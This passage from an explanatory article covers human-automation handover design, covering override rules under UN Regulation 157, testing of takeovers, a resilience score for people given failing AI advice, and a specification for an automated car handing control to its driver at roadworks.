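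Under Regulation 157, a driver can usually override the system, but the detailed rules allow the car to suppress input that is about to cause a collision. They also allow it to delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed. The regulation's introduction nevertheless describes overriding as possible "at any time".

The MITRE guide contains the same conflict. It advises designers to consider giving automation final authority over some time-critical decisions, but also to keep automation subordinate to the operator at all times. The two recommendations come from different publications. SafeTeam leaves the question open, asking designers to consider whether the operator should be able to intervene and what "ripple effects" might follow.

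One possible compromise is the design of Auto-GCAS, a system that automatically pulls an aircraft up before it hits the ground. Two chevrons on the pilot's display move toward each other as the danger grows. They touch at the last moment when a pull-up would still work, and the system then starts the pull-up. The pilot keeps control for as long as possible and knows when the system will intervene.

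MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of a machine acting on false information. A good case for blocking a person's override therefore needs reliable evidence that the person's action would cause immediate harm, not just evidence that the machine is usually better at the task.

SafeTeam illustrates the trade-off between early warning and false alarms with an assistant that predicts when a landing approach will become unstable. If the alert limits are too strict, pilots get nuisance alerts and may abandon good approaches, which is also risky. If the assistant wrongly predicts a stable approach, pilots may feel safe when they aren't. The right limits depend on how harmful each error is.

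McDermott and colleagues want a switch that is "quick and easy to use", but the UN rules require protection against switching off by accident, which makes the button slower. The motorway car can meet both demands because the driver can take control immediately by turning the steering wheel firmly, while the button needs a deliberate press. A machine with only one stop button would have to be either slower to stop or easier to stop by accident.

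### Testing failures and busy people

Engineers can test a hand-over by causing the problem that should trigger it. Under Regulation 157, the approval authority simulates an internal fault in at least one unit of the system and checks the response. Testers may also introduce errors or drive the car to the edge of the conditions it can handle. Simulations can supplement the physical tests but not replace them.

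The authority must not test several simultaneous failures in this check. One practical reason for such a limit is the number of combinations: a system with 50 units has 50 possible single faults but 1,225 possible pairs. But real failures can share a cause. On Air France 447, ice blocked several speed probes at about the same time, so a test of one broken probe would have missed the problem. A designer could also test a few combinations that ice, low sun or a power failure would plausibly produce.

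A test also needs realistic participants, because someone who knows that a fault is coming does not represent a driver absorbed in a film well. Each person's first takeover is the most informative, because people are about a second faster on their second. If 300 people each take over once without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such takeovers would fail. Testing 30 people ten times each gives much weaker evidence about unprepared drivers.

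Testers should also check whether people can cope with a transfer when they are already busy. McDermott and colleagues describe an operator who has to replan eight drone missions at once because the weather has changed. A tester could make all eight drones request help at the same time and measure how long the last one waits. For the motorway car, a fair test would include a driver holding a phone, with a lorry in the next lane.

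### The Resilience Stress Test

Testers also need a way to measure how much a person's performance drops after a failure and how quickly it recovers. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes one for people who receive AI advice. Its Resilience Stress Test measures performance before the advice gets worse and for a set period afterwards.

The test divides each later score by the earlier one, which gives p. If people got 80% right before and 40% right afterwards, p is 0.5. With several equal periods, the overall score is:

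functional resilience = 1 − average of (1 − p), counting any p above 1 as 1

A score of 1 means that people lost no performance. The test also measures the deepest drop and when performance returned to a chosen level, such as 90% of the starting point. Averaging over time distinguishes a brief dip from a long slump, even if both reach the same low point.

Liu reanalysed five public datasets covering 1,074 people and collected no new data. In the clearest case, people chose chess moves with an AI adviser whose accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after 20 trials. Their final choices were good 69.6% of the time in the ten trials before the change, 20.8% in the next five and 32.8% in the last five. Dividing the two later rates by the first gives p = 0.30 and p = 0.47, which average to a score of 0.385.

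People adapted only partly. Of the 48 whose starting scores were high enough to analyse individually, about four got back to 90% of their starting level. The choices they made before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop, which suggests the bad advice caused the loss. But the data cover only ten trials after the change, too few to show whether people would have recovered with more time.

The score also mixes the loss of good advice with any failure to cope with bad advice. Suppose that somebody makes good moves 40% of the time alone and 70% with a good adviser. If the adviser becomes useless and they ignore it completely, their performance falls to 40%. That is the best they can do alone, but p is only 0.57.

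Three other datasets allow a more direct comparison, because people answered once before seeing wrong advice and again afterwards.

| Task | People | Correct before wrong advice | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 | 51.2% | 34.0% |
| Diagnosing skin conditions | 223 | 51.0% | 43.9% |
| Planning trips | 258 | 47.3% | 45.7% |

In trip planning, the final results varied widely with task complexity. Most of that variation was present before people saw the AI's advice, so researchers who recorded only the final answers would have blamed the AI for poor results that came from the difficulty of the questions.

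In the art task, people who did better when the AI's advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (correlation −0.42). Someone who rejects everything the AI suggests can therefore appear resilient to wrong advice. In the fifth dataset, on logical reasoning, a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their own performance judge it more accurately, but it did not measurably improve their answers when the AI was wrong.

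These results support measuring performance directly, both when the machine works and when it fails. They don't validate the test for hand-overs, because the people in these studies received advice and never took control. Liu also inspected the datasets while developing the method, so a new experiment with measures fixed in advance would be stronger evidence.

To adapt the test to the motorway, a researcher could use each driver's manual driving as the baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver normally stays within 30 centimetres of the lane centre 90% of the time. In the four ten-second periods after a takeover, the driver does so 45%, 72%, 90% and 90% of the time. Dividing each figure by 90% gives values of p of 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 1, so the score is 0.825, and the driver is back to normal in the third period.

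A driver who briefly hit a barrier could get the same score, because a collision hardly changes average lane position. The score suits a performance constraint, but the consequence constraint would need a separate limit on collisions and near misses.

### A specification for the roadworks

The specification below is for mapped roadworks and a car travelling at 130 km/h. "Tested" means an experiment or a vehicle test supports the item. "Inferred" means the item follows from accidents, calculations or evidence about a related task. "Conventional" means somebody had to choose a reasonable value.

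| Item | Specification | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of control | A light near the driver's view of the road is on only while the car drives | Inferred from accidents |
| Advance notice | The car tells the driver about the roadworks 2 km ahead, or 55 seconds before reaching them | Inferred from the benefit of expecting a request |
| Request | The film stops, and the car uses sound, vibration and a picture of hands on a wheel | Tested for sound and vibration, in simulators |
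| Escalation | The signal gets stronger within 4 seconds | Conventional |
| Warning time | The request comes 900 metres ahead, 20 seconds before the car would begin to stop | Inferred from the spread of takeover times |
| Driver availability | The car detects two signs of availability every 30 seconds | Conventional |
| Confirmation | The car keeps driving until the driver holds the wheel and looks at the road | Conventional |
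| Override | Firm steering takes control at once, unless it would cause a collision the car has detected | Inferred from accidents and expected cost |
| No response | The car stops off the carriageway if it can, and otherwise before the closed lane | Tested for stopping, on a track |
| Braking | No harder than 4 m/s², except in an emergency | Conventional |
| After the takeover | Steering guidance fades out gradually | Tested in a simulator, where drivers held their lane better but passed closer to obstacles |
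| Handing back | The car takes control again only after the roadworks, and after at least 10 seconds of manual driving | Inferred from simulated dwell times |
| Records | The car logs each step to a tenth of a second, and the steering for a minute afterwards | Inferred from the length of takeovers and recovery |
| Test with people | 300 unprepared drivers take over once each, without a failure | Conventional |

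The 20-second warning is longer than the UN minimum. Including braking time, the driver has 29 seconds before the car stops. Under the illustrative figures, about one driver in 1,000 would still not have taken over by then. The spread of response times in those figures is invented, so the warning time should be the first thing tested with real drivers. If the tests show more very slow responses than assumed, the car should make the takeover request earlier.
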